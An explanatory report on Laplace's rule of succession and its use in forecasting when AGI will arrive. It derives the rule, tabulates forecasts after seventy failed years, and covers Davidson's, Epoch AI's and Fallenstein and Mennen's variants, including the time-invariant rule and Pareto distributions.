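# Laplace's rule of succession and uninformative priors applied to the arrival of AGI

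## What the rule of succession is and how it came to be applied to AGI

Laplace's rule of succession is a formula in probability theory that estimates the chance an event will happen on the next occasion, using only the number of past occasions and how often the event happened on them. It is named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827), whose best-known example was the rising of the sun. Forecasters still use it for events with little or no track record.

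Since 2013 a small number of researchers have applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, software that can do any mental work a person can do. They usually treat each year of AI research as one failed attempt to build AGI and calculate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Seventy failed years give a chance of about one in seventy for the coming year. Most of the disagreement is about the inputs to this calculation, and some of it predates computers.

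### The sunrise problem

The sunrise example predates Laplace. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces it back at least to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would seem ridiculous, even though past experience is our only assurance of it. By the end of the 1740s, Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, had found a way to infer the unknown chance of an event from a run of outcomes. His friend Richard Price published the method in 1764, after Bayes's death, with an appendix that applied it to Hume's example. Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will return. Each return raises the person's expectation of another, but no number of returns makes the next one certain.

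Laplace arrived at the same approach in 1774, apparently without knowing Bayes's work, and set out the sunrise calculation in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* of 1814. Tom Davidson restates the problem in modern terms in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on every one of the N days so far. What is the chance that it rises tomorrow? Davidson points out that the obvious answer, the fraction of days on which it has risen (100%), cannot be right when N is small, since three sunrises do not justify certainty about a fourth.

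Laplace's answer avoids the trouble. After n trials with s successes,

chance of success on the next trial = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

Three sunrises in three days give a probability of 4/5 for another the next day. When every trial has been a success, the formula becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) also writes this as 1 − 1/(n + 2), which shows that the remaining doubt shrinks as n grows. For an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of AGI, s is zero and the chance that it happens on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

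Laplace dated the earliest history to 5,000 years before his own time, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds on another sunrise were 1,826,214 to one. Zabell thinks Laplace may have received more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote. Those who mocked him tended to leave out his next sentence, in which he added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. His figure was for someone who knew only how many times the sun had risen. Price had similarly cautioned that his own deductions presupposed total ignorance of nature. Augustus De Morgan, the logician who did most to popularise Laplace in England, described the rule's results as minimum figures that other sources of knowledge could raise.

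The same caveat applies to AGI, except that knowledge of AI could move the estimate either way, whereas astronomy can only make a person more confident that the sun will rise. In 2021, Davidson thought the best AI systems were so far from AGI that this type of calculation overstated the chance of its arriving in the next few years. He also listed as a weakness that the calculation leaves out how quickly the field is closing the gap, which some people regard as the most important evidence.

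### Trials, priors and posteriors

A *trial* is one attempt that either succeeds or fails. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that the trials do not influence one another. A *prior* is the distribution of belief over the possible values of p before anyone sees the results of the trials, and the *posterior* is the distribution after taking those results into account. An *uninformative prior* is one that a person picks by a formal rule to express ignorance, without using knowledge of the case. Laplace picked the uniform prior, under which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51.

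A traveller arrives in a country whose climate she knows nothing about and counts the days until it rains. Under a uniform prior on p, the daily chance of rain, she gives rain on the first day a probability of 1/2. A dry first day rules out only the hypothesis that it rains every day, but it also makes a wet climate less credible than a dry one. After each dry day, she multiplies the weight on each value of p by 1 − p, the chance of a dry day given that value.

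After ten dry days, the hypothesis that it rains on half of all days keeps only about a thousandth of its original weight, while rain on one day in ten keeps about a third and rain on one day in a hundred keeps nine tenths (own arithmetic). Her posterior is therefore concentrated on low values of p. Laplace's formula gives its average as (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), so the chance of rain on the eleventh day is one in twelve, or about 8%, rather than the zero she would get from the fraction of rainy days so far.

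A shortcut that Davidson credits to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gives the same answer. If we pretend that the traveller had already observed one wet day and one dry day before she landed, she has seen one wet day in twelve, so the estimate is 1/12. Davidson calls these imaginary days virtual observations, and the wet one is a virtual success. The virtual success keeps the estimate above zero, however long the dry spell lasts.

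The dry spell also lengthens her median wait for the first rain, from one day on arrival to eleven days after ten dry ones. Davidson gives the same eleven-day figure for a rain example of his own. In general, the rule puts even odds on a first success within a further period about as long as the one that has already passed, so after decades of AI research without AGI, it gives a median wait of decades more.

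Zabell cites a remark by the statistician R. A. Fisher that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so it can fail only in cases that don't satisfy them. Critics have attacked two of those assumptions since the nineteenth century. One is the uniform prior, which assigns a probability of one half on the first trial to any event about which the user is sufficiently ignorant. John Maynard Keynes asked whether, for a person who knows no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half. The other assumption is that watching an event resembles drawing balls from an urn, which George Boole observed must hold for the rule to be valid. What this means is fairly clear for a coin or a die, but much less clear for a year of scientific research, in which people learn from what failed the year before.

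The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made a related complaint. He argued that the chance of drawing the one black ball among ten million is a fact about the urn, and anyone who gives a different figure is mistaken, while the probability of a sunrise varies from person to person. Davidson concedes at the outset that his probabilities for AGI are likewise reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

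### Why anyone would use it for AGI

The calculation is attractive because it needs so little information. According to Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, the only inputs are the number of years people have spent trying to create AGI and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Nobody has to settle which methods will work or how much progress has already been made. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, an explainer of Davidson's report, contrasts this with the approach of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who based her forecast on a comparison with the human brain. Davidson starts by assuming that we know almost nothing about how AI development works.

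Davidson illustrates the intended state of mind with a thought experiment. A person goes into isolation in 1956. Once a year she receives figures on the number of AI researchers and the computing power they use, along with the news that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asks what probability she should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later date. Laplace's rule in its simplest form uses only the yearly news. Davidson calls this an "outside view", a term he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for a forecast based on the record of comparable cases, made without examining the plan for the current one. He offers the result as a starting point that she should adjust once she leaves isolation.

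Nobody is in fact that isolated, so it is fair to question what such a starting point is worth. Issawiki partly defends it with an analogy. Someone who wants to know how long a building will stand should use evidence from other buildings, but someone who had never seen another building could go only by the age of this one. That estimate might well be wrong, but it would still be reasonable, because with so little data every other method would go wrong too.

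The defence works only if AGI is like the first building anyone has seen. Davidson thinks it is not, because there have been many ambitious research projects before this one and they rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who knows that, he argues, should not begin from even odds. Much of the dispute over the rule is about whether the history of other technologies can be used to estimate how hard AGI is.

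The calculation needs a date from which to count and a description of what would end the count. The usual start is the workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956, from which most accounts date the field of AI. The workshop's proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Starting there makes sense because a year counts as a failed attempt only if someone was trying to build AGI, and Davidson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the view that human-level or superhuman AI had been the field's goal all along. If 1957 is the first failed year and 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been seventy failed years.

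The count of failures ends when AGI arrives. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can match any human at nearly every kind of mental work without costing more than the human would. A set of narrower systems that met this standard together would qualify. A machine that matched a human at a thousand times the price would be too expensive to count. Other people define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can change which years count as failures.

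### Who has applied it

The earliest use that Davidson mentions is *Predicting AGI* (2013), a working paper by Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, then a student at Berkeley. The paper forecasts when researchers will have a clear idea how much further work AGI requires, rather than when AGI will arrive. Its introduction, quoted in MIRI's *New Paper*, compares reaching this point to a plane starting to taxi, and AGI's arrival to takeoff. Fallenstein and Mennen used Laplace's rule as one of their arguments for a particular long-tailed curve, the Pareto distribution. They concluded from this curve that people preparing for AGI should put much more weight on short-term strategies than they would under a bell curve with the same median.

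The philosopher Toby Ord presented the rule in a seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford as a simple way to form a prior for events without precedent. An undated notice of the seminar describes the rule's main property, which is that belief that the event will happen declines steadily as time passes without it. The notice does not mention AGI, but AGI is an event without precedent.

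The argument also circulated informally in the same community. Davidson acknowledges that people had used the rule in discussions of AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their time and money. Issawiki's entry on the argument links to one such post, about its author's personal reasons for working on AI safety.

Davidson's report counted 64 years of failed attempts at AGI up to 2020, which made the chance of success in the next year 1/66 and the chance by the end of 2036 about 20%. He chose 2036 to allow comparison with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%. Davidson calculated the Laplace figure mainly to show its problems, which he considered severe. He replaced the uniform prior with a family of alternatives and arrived at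 a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, though he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. His shorter piece, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, argued more generally that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance of happening in the first period.

In July 2022, Sevilla and Erdil of Epoch AI showed in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the standard formula gives different answers depending on whether the forecaster counts in years or days, and they proposed a version whose answers don't depend on the unit of time. Their examples were pandemics and earthquakes, and they mention AGI only in their references to Davidson. They also cite a forecast by the group Samotsvety, which used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO.

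Sevilla and Erdil recommend their version as a rule of thumb, but acknowledge that it gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a success to take a long time and the record is still short. They consider it safe to use once the record is long enough to outweigh the forecaster's initial beliefs.

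## How seventy years without AGI become a chance of about one in seventy

After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance that it arrives in the next year. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and also gives a formula for longer periods, which a forecaster needs to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036.

The calculation needs only Laplace's two assumptions, that AGI has the same unknown chance p of arriving each year and that the prior on p is uniform. Because p is unknown, each year's result is evidence about p and so about the next year. The years would be independent only for someone who already knew p.

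### Weighing the possible values of p

In the 1902 English translation of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace leads up to the rule with an urn that holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn holds either one ball of each colour, in which case the chance of two white draws is 1/4, or two white balls, in which case it is 1.

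Laplace treats these two hypotheses as equally likely initially, then weights each by how likely the two white draws would be if it were true. The weights are 1/4 and 1, or 1/5 and 4/5 when scaled to add up to one. A third white draw has a chance of 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so its overall chance is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

The rule of succession is the same calculation with a continuous range of hypotheses. Each value of p, the yearly chance of AGI, is a hypothesis about how hard AGI is to build, and the uniform prior gives them all equal weight at the start. The chance of a year without AGI is 1 − p, so the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n, which statisticians call the likelihood. After those n years, each value of p keeps that fraction of its original weight.

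After 70 years without AGI, a yearly chance of 10% keeps about one part in 1,600 of its prior weight, 5% keeps about 3%, 1% keeps about half, and 0.1% keeps 93% (own arithmetic). The record therefore almost rules out an easy project with a one-in-ten chance each year, but it barely distinguishes a very hard project from an impossible one.

The remaining weights no longer add up to one. Their total is the area under the curve (1 − p)^n between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing by this total gives the posterior:

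density at p = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n.

The chance of success next year is the average of p under this posterior. To find it, we need the area under p(1 − p)^n. Because p equals 1 − (1 − p), this is the area under (1 − p)^n minus the area under (1 − p)^(n + 1), or

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

Multiplying by n + 1 gives 1/(n + 2), Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened. Zabell derives the general formula, for any number of successes, as a ratio of two such areas.

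For n = 70 the average is 1/72, or 1.4%, but the posterior is lopsided. It is highest at p = 0 and falls steadily to p = 1. Half of the probability lies below p = 0.97%, and 95% lies below 4.1% (own arithmetic). Someone who accepts the rule should therefore think the true yearly chance is slightly more likely than not to be under 1%. The average is higher because it includes larger, less likely values.

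### One virtual success and one virtual failure

The uniform prior and the posterior both belong to a family of curves known as beta distributions. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the curve. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

and its average is a/(a + b). With a = b = 1 both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

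Beta distributions are easy to update because you only have to count successes and failures, which is one reason Davidson gives for building his own framework on them. A success multiplies the weight on each value of p by p, which adds one to a, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − p, which adds one to b. After n failures, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1, n + 1), whose average is 1/(n + 2), as before.

Beta(1, 1) represents one virtual success and one virtual failure. Adding the seventy real failures from 1957 to 2026 gives one success in 72 observations, or 1/72. The real failures account for 70 of the 72 in the denominator, but the 1 in the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Other uninformative priors put a different number there.

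### The chance that a run of failures continues

Most forecasts concern a period longer than a year, and for these we need the chance that the failures continue. The chance of n failures in a row, counted from the start, is the average of (1 − p)^n under the uniform prior, and the derivation above has already produced it:

chance of n failures from the start = 1/(n + 1).

Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the same answer, since 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) cancels to 1/(n + 1).

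The second formula assumes that n failures have already happened and asks about the next t years. Laplace has a general principle for such questions: divide the chance of the past and future events together by the chance of the past event alone. Here the chance of n + t failures is 1/(n + t + 1) and the chance of n failures is 1/(n + 1), so

chance of no success in the next t years = (n + 1)/(n + t + 1).

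The chance of a success at some point in those t years is whatever remains, t/(n + t + 1).

Zabell reaches both results by a route that does not mention p. Under the uniform prior, every possible number of successes in a series of N trials is equally likely. There are N + 1 possible numbers, from 0 to N, so the chance of no successes at all is 1/(N + 1). He credits the English philosopher C. D. Broad with working out in 1918 what happens when someone draws balls from an urn that holds a finite number of them, without putting any back. The answer does not depend on the size of the urn and matches Laplace's exactly. (Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found the same rule in 1799.)

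The finite version of the rule helps with an old objection. Critics such as Keynes disliked talk of the probability of an unknown probability, and it is hard to say what fact about the world the "true" yearly chance of AGI would be. In the finite version, a forecaster needs only beliefs about how many years in a stretch will be successes, plus the assumption, called exchangeability, that the order of successes and failures makes no difference. A difficulty remains for AGI, because a forecaster may well think that success was less likely in 1957 than it is now, and then the order does matter.

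Broad also noticed that if every ball drawn so far has been black, the rule gives only a small chance that the whole urn is black, unless the sample is a large part of the urn. Philosophers saw this as a serious setback for justifying induction by probability, because even a long run of confirming cases would not make a general law probable. For AGI, the same formula gives a chance of only 71/1,001, or 7%, that the first thousand years of research will all fail (own arithmetic).

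### What the rule gives after 70 failures

The figures below assume that 2026 ends without AGI. They are this report's own calculations from t/(n + t + 1) with n = 70.

| By the end of | Further years (t) | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1/72 = 1.4% |
| 2030 | 4 | 4/75 = 5.3% |
| 2036 | 10 | 10/81 = 12.3% |
| 2050 | 24 | 24/95 = 25.3% |
| 2097 | 71 | 71/142 = 50% |
| 2126 | 100 | 100/171 = 58.5% |
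| 2665 | 639 | 639/710 = 90% |

The median arrival date is 2097, because the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% when t equals n + 1, which here is 71 years. The chance then rises very slowly, taking another 568 years to reach 90%.

The figure of 1/72 is easy to confuse with 1/71, the chance that the rule gave in 1956 to seventy failures in a row. The second figure measures how surprising the record is, and it is low enough to raise doubts about the prior. Multiplying the two gives 1/5,112, the chance that someone using the rule in 1956 would have assigned to AGI first arriving in 2027. Davidson also distinguishes this kind of unconditional probability from the probability for a year given that AGI has not arrived earlier. The unconditional probabilities for all years form a beta-geometric distribution.

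The average waiting time is infinite, so we have to use the median as the summary. If p were known, the average wait would be 1/p years, or 100 years at p = 1% and 10,000 years at p = 0.01%. When p is unknown, we have to average 1/p over the posterior. Values of p between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 contribute about 160 years to that average. Values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 are about ten times less probable but imply waits about ten times as long, so they contribute roughly another 160 years (own arithmetic). Each further tenfold step towards zero adds about the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

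The expected wait remains infinite after any number of failures, because the posterior always leaves some density next to p = 0. The median wait is finite because a wait of a million years affects it no more than a wait of a hundred. Davidson describes the long tail as a power law and finds that the continuous limit of Laplace's rule is a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had used. When he compared the two curves for AGI, they matched closely by 1970 and were almost indistinguishable by 2020.

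### How the answer has moved since 2020

Davidson reached his figure of 20% by 2036 by multiplying the yearly chances of failure over the 16 years that followed the 64 failures of 1957 to 2020:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80.

That leaves a 16/81 chance of AGI, or 19.8%. His printed product ends at 81/82, which is one factor too many for sixteen years. The extra factor would raise the answer to 20.7%, but both figures round to the 0.2 he gives. For the hundred years to 2120 he gives 61%, which matches the formula's 100/165.

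Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) counted 65 failures and put the chance for 2022 at 1/67. When Davidson returned to the subject in 2022, he used 66 failures, which gave a chance of 1/68. With 70 failures, the chance is 1/72. The table shows these figures and other results implied by the same counts. Entries not attributed above are this report's own calculations.

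| Last failed year | Failures | Chance for the next year | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 64 | 1/66 | 16/81 = 19.8% | 2085 |
| 2021 | 65 | 1/67 | 15/81 = 18.5% | 2087 |
| 2022 | 66 | 1/68 | 14/81 = 17.3% | 2089 |
| 2026 | 70 | 1/72 | 10/81 = 12.3% | 2097 |

The chance of AGI in the next year has hardly changed, but the chance by 2036 has dropped by more than a third. Most of the drop comes from having less time left, not from learning that AGI is hard. In 2026, ten years remain until the end of 2036, compared with sixteen at the end of 2020. For a ten-year period, the rule gives 10/75, or 13.3%, after 64 failures and 12.3% after 70. The six extra failures therefore lowered the chance by one percentage point, and the shorter period lowered it by about six and a half.

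Under Laplace's rule, the median date for AGI moves two years later for every year that passes without it. The date is the current year plus the estimated remaining wait in years, and both increase by one with each such year.

A yearly drop in a forecast does not by itself prove that the forecast was too high to begin with, because the small drops can balance an unlikely but very large rise. At the end of 2020, the rule gave a 16/81 chance of AGI by 2036. It also gave a 1/66 chance that AGI would arrive in 2021, which would raise the probability of AGI by 2036 to 100%, and a 65/66 chance that it would not, which would lower the probability to 15/81. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 16/81.

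### Why the yearly chance falls while p stays the same

The derivation assumes that p is the same every year, yet the forecast for the next year falls from 1/66 to 1/67 to 1/68. As Epoch AI points out, the forecast expresses our belief about p. It falls because each additional year without AGI is more evidence that AI research was never very likely to succeed in any year.

Davidson illustrates the difference with a red button, although he uses the example to make a point about combining several forecasting rules. A coin toss has settled whether each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound (heads) or a 1% chance (tails). Someone who has not seen the coin should give the first press a 40.5% chance of a pop, the average of the two. If she presses the button and hears nothing, her probability for heads falls from 50% to about 17%, because silence was much more likely after tails. Her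 probability of a pop on the second press falls to about 14% (own arithmetic), even though the button works exactly as it did before. Laplace's rule updates in the same way, but over a whole range of possible buttons instead of two.

If she had already known p, the chance of success on each press of the button, she would have learned nothing from the silence. The waiting time would then follow a geometric distribution, in which the chance of success on the next trial never changes. Davidson rejects this model for AGI. He accepts 1/300 as an initial yearly chance, but thinks it would be unreasonable to keep that figure after 10,000 years of sustained failure.

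Under Laplace's rule, each further year without AGI lowers the estimated chance for the next year. The chance is 1/72 for 2027 and, if AGI has not arrived before then, 1/81 for 2036. Taking this decline into account, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12.3%. A forecaster who holds the yearly chance at 1/72 would calculate the chance of ten more failures as (71/72)^10 and overestimate the chance of AGI at 13.1%. Adding 1/72 ten times gives a larger overestimate of 13.9%.

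Holding the yearly chance fixed always overstates the chance of AGI over periods longer than a year. If p is low, it is low in every year, so a long run of failures is more likely than the average p suggests. Over ten years the error is under one percentage point, smaller than the effect of most of the choices a forecaster makes, but it grows with the period. By 2097 the fixed chance gives 63% where the rule gives 50%, and by 2126 it gives 75% where the rule gives 58.5%. The fixed chance also moves the median date from 2097 to 2076 and makes the average wait 72 years instead of infinite (own arithmetic).

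## Counting in years, months or decades

The 12.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes from counting each calendar year as one attempt. AI research isn't divided into yearly attempts, so a forecaster could just as well count months or decades, but Laplace's rule gives a different answer for each. The differences are very large at the start of a project and small after 70 years. The time-invariant rule that Sevilla and Erdil propose removes them.

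### Two seismologists

In their example, seismologists in an imaginary region called Exampletopia have recorded no earthquakes for ten years, and the local architects want to know the chance of another ten years without one. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as a single trial, so Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. Her assistant Byron treats it as ten trials of one year each. He multiplies the chances of a quiet year for each of the next ten years, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, and gets 11/21, or 52%.

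Both applied the rule correctly to the same record. If they divide the decade into N equal periods, the answer is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which falls from 2/3 towards 1/2 as N grows. Counting in months gives 50.2% (own arithmetic). Sevilla and Erdil call this dependence absurd, because how someone divides up a record has nothing to do with earthquakes.

They trace the disagreement to the uniform prior. Ada spreads her belief evenly over the chance of an earthquake per decade, so before she sees any records she gives a decade without one a probability of 1/2. Byron spreads his evenly over the chance per year, which gives a first decade without an earthquake a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

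Ada and Byron may feel equally ignorant, but their priors differ enormously. If the yearly chance of an earthquake is 50%, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is about one in a thousand, so the chance of an earthquake during the decade is about 99.9%. Byron's prior puts half its weight on yearly chances above 50%, so he starts out giving a 50% probability that the chance per decade is at least 99.9%. Ada gives this a probability of one in a thousand (own arithmetic). Someone who knows nothing about the chance per year also knows nothing about the chance per decade, but no prior is flat over both.

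### What the unit does to forecasts of AGI

Davidson calculated what Laplace's rule would have implied in 1956 about the chance of AGI within ten years. The answer is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The rule gives n failures in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), and the decade contains five, ten or 120 trials depending on the unit. Davidson sees no reason to prefer one of these units to the others. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* he adds that the choice matters most near the start date.

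To see how much it matters later, suppose that each trial lasts M years. A record of T failed years then contains T/M failures, and the next t years contain t/M further trials. Putting these numbers into the formula for the chance of a success, and multiplying top and bottom by M, gives

chance of success in the next t years = t/(T + t + M).

The choice of time unit therefore matters only if the unit is long compared with the record and the forecast period combined. The table applies the formula to AGI. Three of the figures are Davidson's, and the rest were calculated for this report.

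| Length of a trial | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 10 failed years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failed years | Initial chance of 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 1/8 |
| Two years | 83% | 45.5% | 12.2% | 1/36 |
| One year | 91% | 47.6% | 12.3% | 1/71 |
| One month | 99% | 49.8% | 12.5% | 1/841 |

After 70 years without AGI, counting in decades instead of months changes the forecast by only 1.4 percentage points. Davidson's rule of thumb is that dividing time more finely makes little difference once there are more than about five trials in the past and more than five in the forecast period. Decades don't meet this condition, because only one trial lies between now and the end of 2036, but they still give nearly the same answer.

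The forecasts agree only after a run of failures that was very unlikely under most versions of the rule, as the last column shows. Someone who started with a uniform prior on the monthly chance would have given 70 failed years a probability of 1/841, compared with 1/8 for someone who counted decades. The unit hardly affects the forecast from 2026 onwards, but it changes the probability of the record by a factor of about a hundred, and therefore how strongly the record counts against the prior.

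### Cutting time ever finer

One remedy is to keep shortening the time unit, because the answer changes less and less as the unit shrinks. Sevilla and Erdil credit this idea to Eric Neyman and carry out the calculation in an appendix.

Divide the T failed years into N equal pieces. The next t years then contain Nt/T pieces of the same length. Laplace's rule gives

chance of no success in the next t years = (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1).

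Dividing top and bottom by N turns this into

(1 + 1/N)/(1 + t/T + 1/N).

As N grows, 1/N shrinks to nothing and leaves the time-invariant rule:

chance of no success in the next t years = 1/(1 + t/T).

(Sevilla and Erdil print a 2 where the last 1 in the first denominator should be, which makes no difference in the limit.)

The formula depends only on the ratio of the forecast period to the record, which is the same in years, days or seconds, so Ada and Byron would both get 1/2. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving is 1/71 in 2027 and 10/80, or 12.5%, by the end of 2036. The median arrival date is 2096, one year earlier than with yearly trials (own arithmetic).

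With time cut this finely, the forecaster works with a rate, λ, the expected number of arrivals per year, instead of a chance per trial. The uniform prior on p becomes a flat prior on λ from zero to infinity. This prior is improper because its total weight is infinite, so the rule gives no sensible forecast before any years have been observed. After T years without AGI, the weights add up to one, and the average value of λ is 1/T.

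Sevilla and Erdil start from a different improper prior, proportional to 1/λ. With no successes on record, this prior implies that success will never come, so they add one virtual success, which gives the same formula as Neyman's limit.

### A route through computer programs

Sevilla and Erdil also reach the formula through a weak form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. They write the record as a string of zeros, one for each period without a success, and allow only programs that print k zeros followed by endless ones. Each program then amounts to k written in binary.

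Under a standard way of encoding such numbers, the program for k gets a weight of about 1/k². A record of N zeros rules out every program with k below N, and the remaining weights add up to about 1/N. Let f be the forecast period as a fraction of the record. The programs that print at least fN more zeros have a total weight of about 1/((1 + f)N). Dividing this total by the first gives 1/(1 + f) as the chance that the zeros continue that long, which is the time-invariant rule again.

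The agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because the result depends on the encoding. With a more compact code, the weights can fall only slightly faster than 1/k. For a long record, the same calculation then gives a probability close to 100% that the zeros continue for another fN periods (own arithmetic). The argument also assumes that a one eventually appears. Sevilla and Erdil note that without this assumption, the program that prints zeros for ever gains more and more weight as the record grows.

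The rule also matches a formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived by assuming that an observer is equally likely to encounter a thing at any point in that thing's lifetime.

### When the time-invariant rule misleads

The rule still includes a virtual success after the unit is removed, which makes low rates artificially unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the observed period, T, is much shorter than the forecast period. As T approaches zero, so does the chance of no success, however short the forecast. At the end of 1957, after one failed year, the rule would have given a 69/70 chance, or 98.6%, of AGI by the end of 2026 (own arithmetic). A ten-year forecast based on 70 failed years avoids this problem, but a thousand-year forecast does not.

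Their example of large earthquakes in Chile shows how much the virtual success can matter compared with the time unit. They estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within seven and a half years. Based on only the last three such earthquakes, the prior proportional to 1/λ gives 62%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. The gap is smaller with the full record of 14 earthquakes since 1906, where the 1/λ prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%.

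The 62% includes no virtual success. Adding one raises it to 77%, almost the same as Laplace's figure (own arithmetic). Nearly all of the gap between the 62% and Laplace's figure in the shorter record therefore comes from the one virtual earthquake, and very little from counting in months. In the longer record, the real earthquakes outweigh the virtual one. This cannot happen with AGI, because there are no real successes to count and the first one would end the forecast.

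### Choosing a natural unit

Jonas Moss suggests that the forecaster choose the unit of time that is natural for the problem and put the uniform prior on the chance of AGI per unit. To work in any other unit, the forecaster first converts that prior.

If the natural unit for AGI is a decade, the converted prior on the yearly chance is Beta(1, 10), which has one virtual success and ten virtual failures. The chance of AGI in the first year is then 1/11 instead of 1/2. After 70 failed years, the chance for 2027 is 1/81, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 11.1%, the same as when the forecaster counts in decades (own arithmetic).

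There is no obvious way to identify the natural unit of time for AI research. In Moss's method, the forecaster initially gives even odds of success within one unit. A unit of a decade means even odds of AGI by the end of 1966, and a century means even odds by the end of 2056. With a century as the unit, the chance by 2036 falls to 10/180, or 5.6% (own arithmetic). Choosing the unit therefore amounts to judging how hard AGI looked at the outset. The time-invariant rule corresponds to a unit of zero length and gives the highest chance of any rule in this family.

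Davidson makes that judgement directly. He suggests fixing the chance of AGI over a period of calendar time, for example 10% in the first 20 years, and choosing the chance on the first trial to match. With one virtual success, the first-trial chance is 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2,161 for monthly ones, and both give identical forecasts for any whole number of years (own arithmetic).

Sevilla and Erdil find both approaches reasonable, and consider Davidson's especially strong when there is good information about comparable cases. They object that both require complicated choices, whereas their own rule gives a quick estimate without them. That is a practical advantage, but the estimate still depends on an implicit assumption about difficulty.

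### The Pareto distribution

The time-invariant rule can also describe the total time from the start date to AGI. After T failed years, the chance that the total exceeds x years is T/x, for any x greater than T. This is a Pareto distribution, or power law. In its general form the chance is (T/x)^α, and the time-invariant rule has α = 1. A larger α makes very long waits less likely.

Davidson points out that a Pareto distribution looks the same at every scale. With α = 1, a project that has failed for 20 years has an even chance of succeeding in the next 20, and one that has failed for 30 years has an even chance of succeeding in the next 30. He finds this reasonable once a project has taken far longer than people expected, but not in its first few years.

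An AI-generated abstract of the 2013 paper by Fallenstein and Mennen lists three arguments for using this distribution. One is dimensional analysis, which uses the units of quantities to work out how they can be related. If the only known length of time is the T years already passed, a forecast for the next t years can depend only on the ratio t/T. Any other formula would need a second length of time, such as a typical project duration, which the forecaster does not have. Only power laws meet this condition for every T, but it does not determine the exponent.

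Another argument connects the Pareto distribution with stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent quantities that follow them are added together. All of them except the bell curve have power-law tails. This is relevant if the time to AGI is the sum of many steps, a few of which could take extremely long. The remaining argument applies Laplace's rule itself to a constant but unknown rate, which gives an exponent of 1.

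Davidson also credits Fallenstein and Mennen with an argument against the bell curve. Its tail falls so steeply that the longer AGI takes, the more confident a forecaster becomes that it will arrive in the following year. With a bell curve centred on 2096 and a standard deviation of 25 years, the chance for the following year is about 3% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2096, and about 9% after another 50 years of failure. The Pareto distribution gives 0.7% and 0.5% at the same dates (own arithmetic). Davidson thinks that after 500 years of sustained effort, nobody should grow more confident with each failure that AGI will arrive the next year.

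That bell curve also gives less than a 1% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, while a Pareto distribution with the same median gives 12.5% (own arithmetic). This near-term difference is the reason for Fallenstein and Mennen's advice on short-term strategies.

According to the abstract, the model gives a 13% chance of success within 30 years and a 20% chance between 40 and 90 years ahead. The 20% matches a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 and 57 failed years from 1957 to 2013, since 57/97 − 57/147 = 0.20. The same distribution gives a 34% chance (30/87) for the next 30 years, so the 13% is doubtful (own arithmetic).

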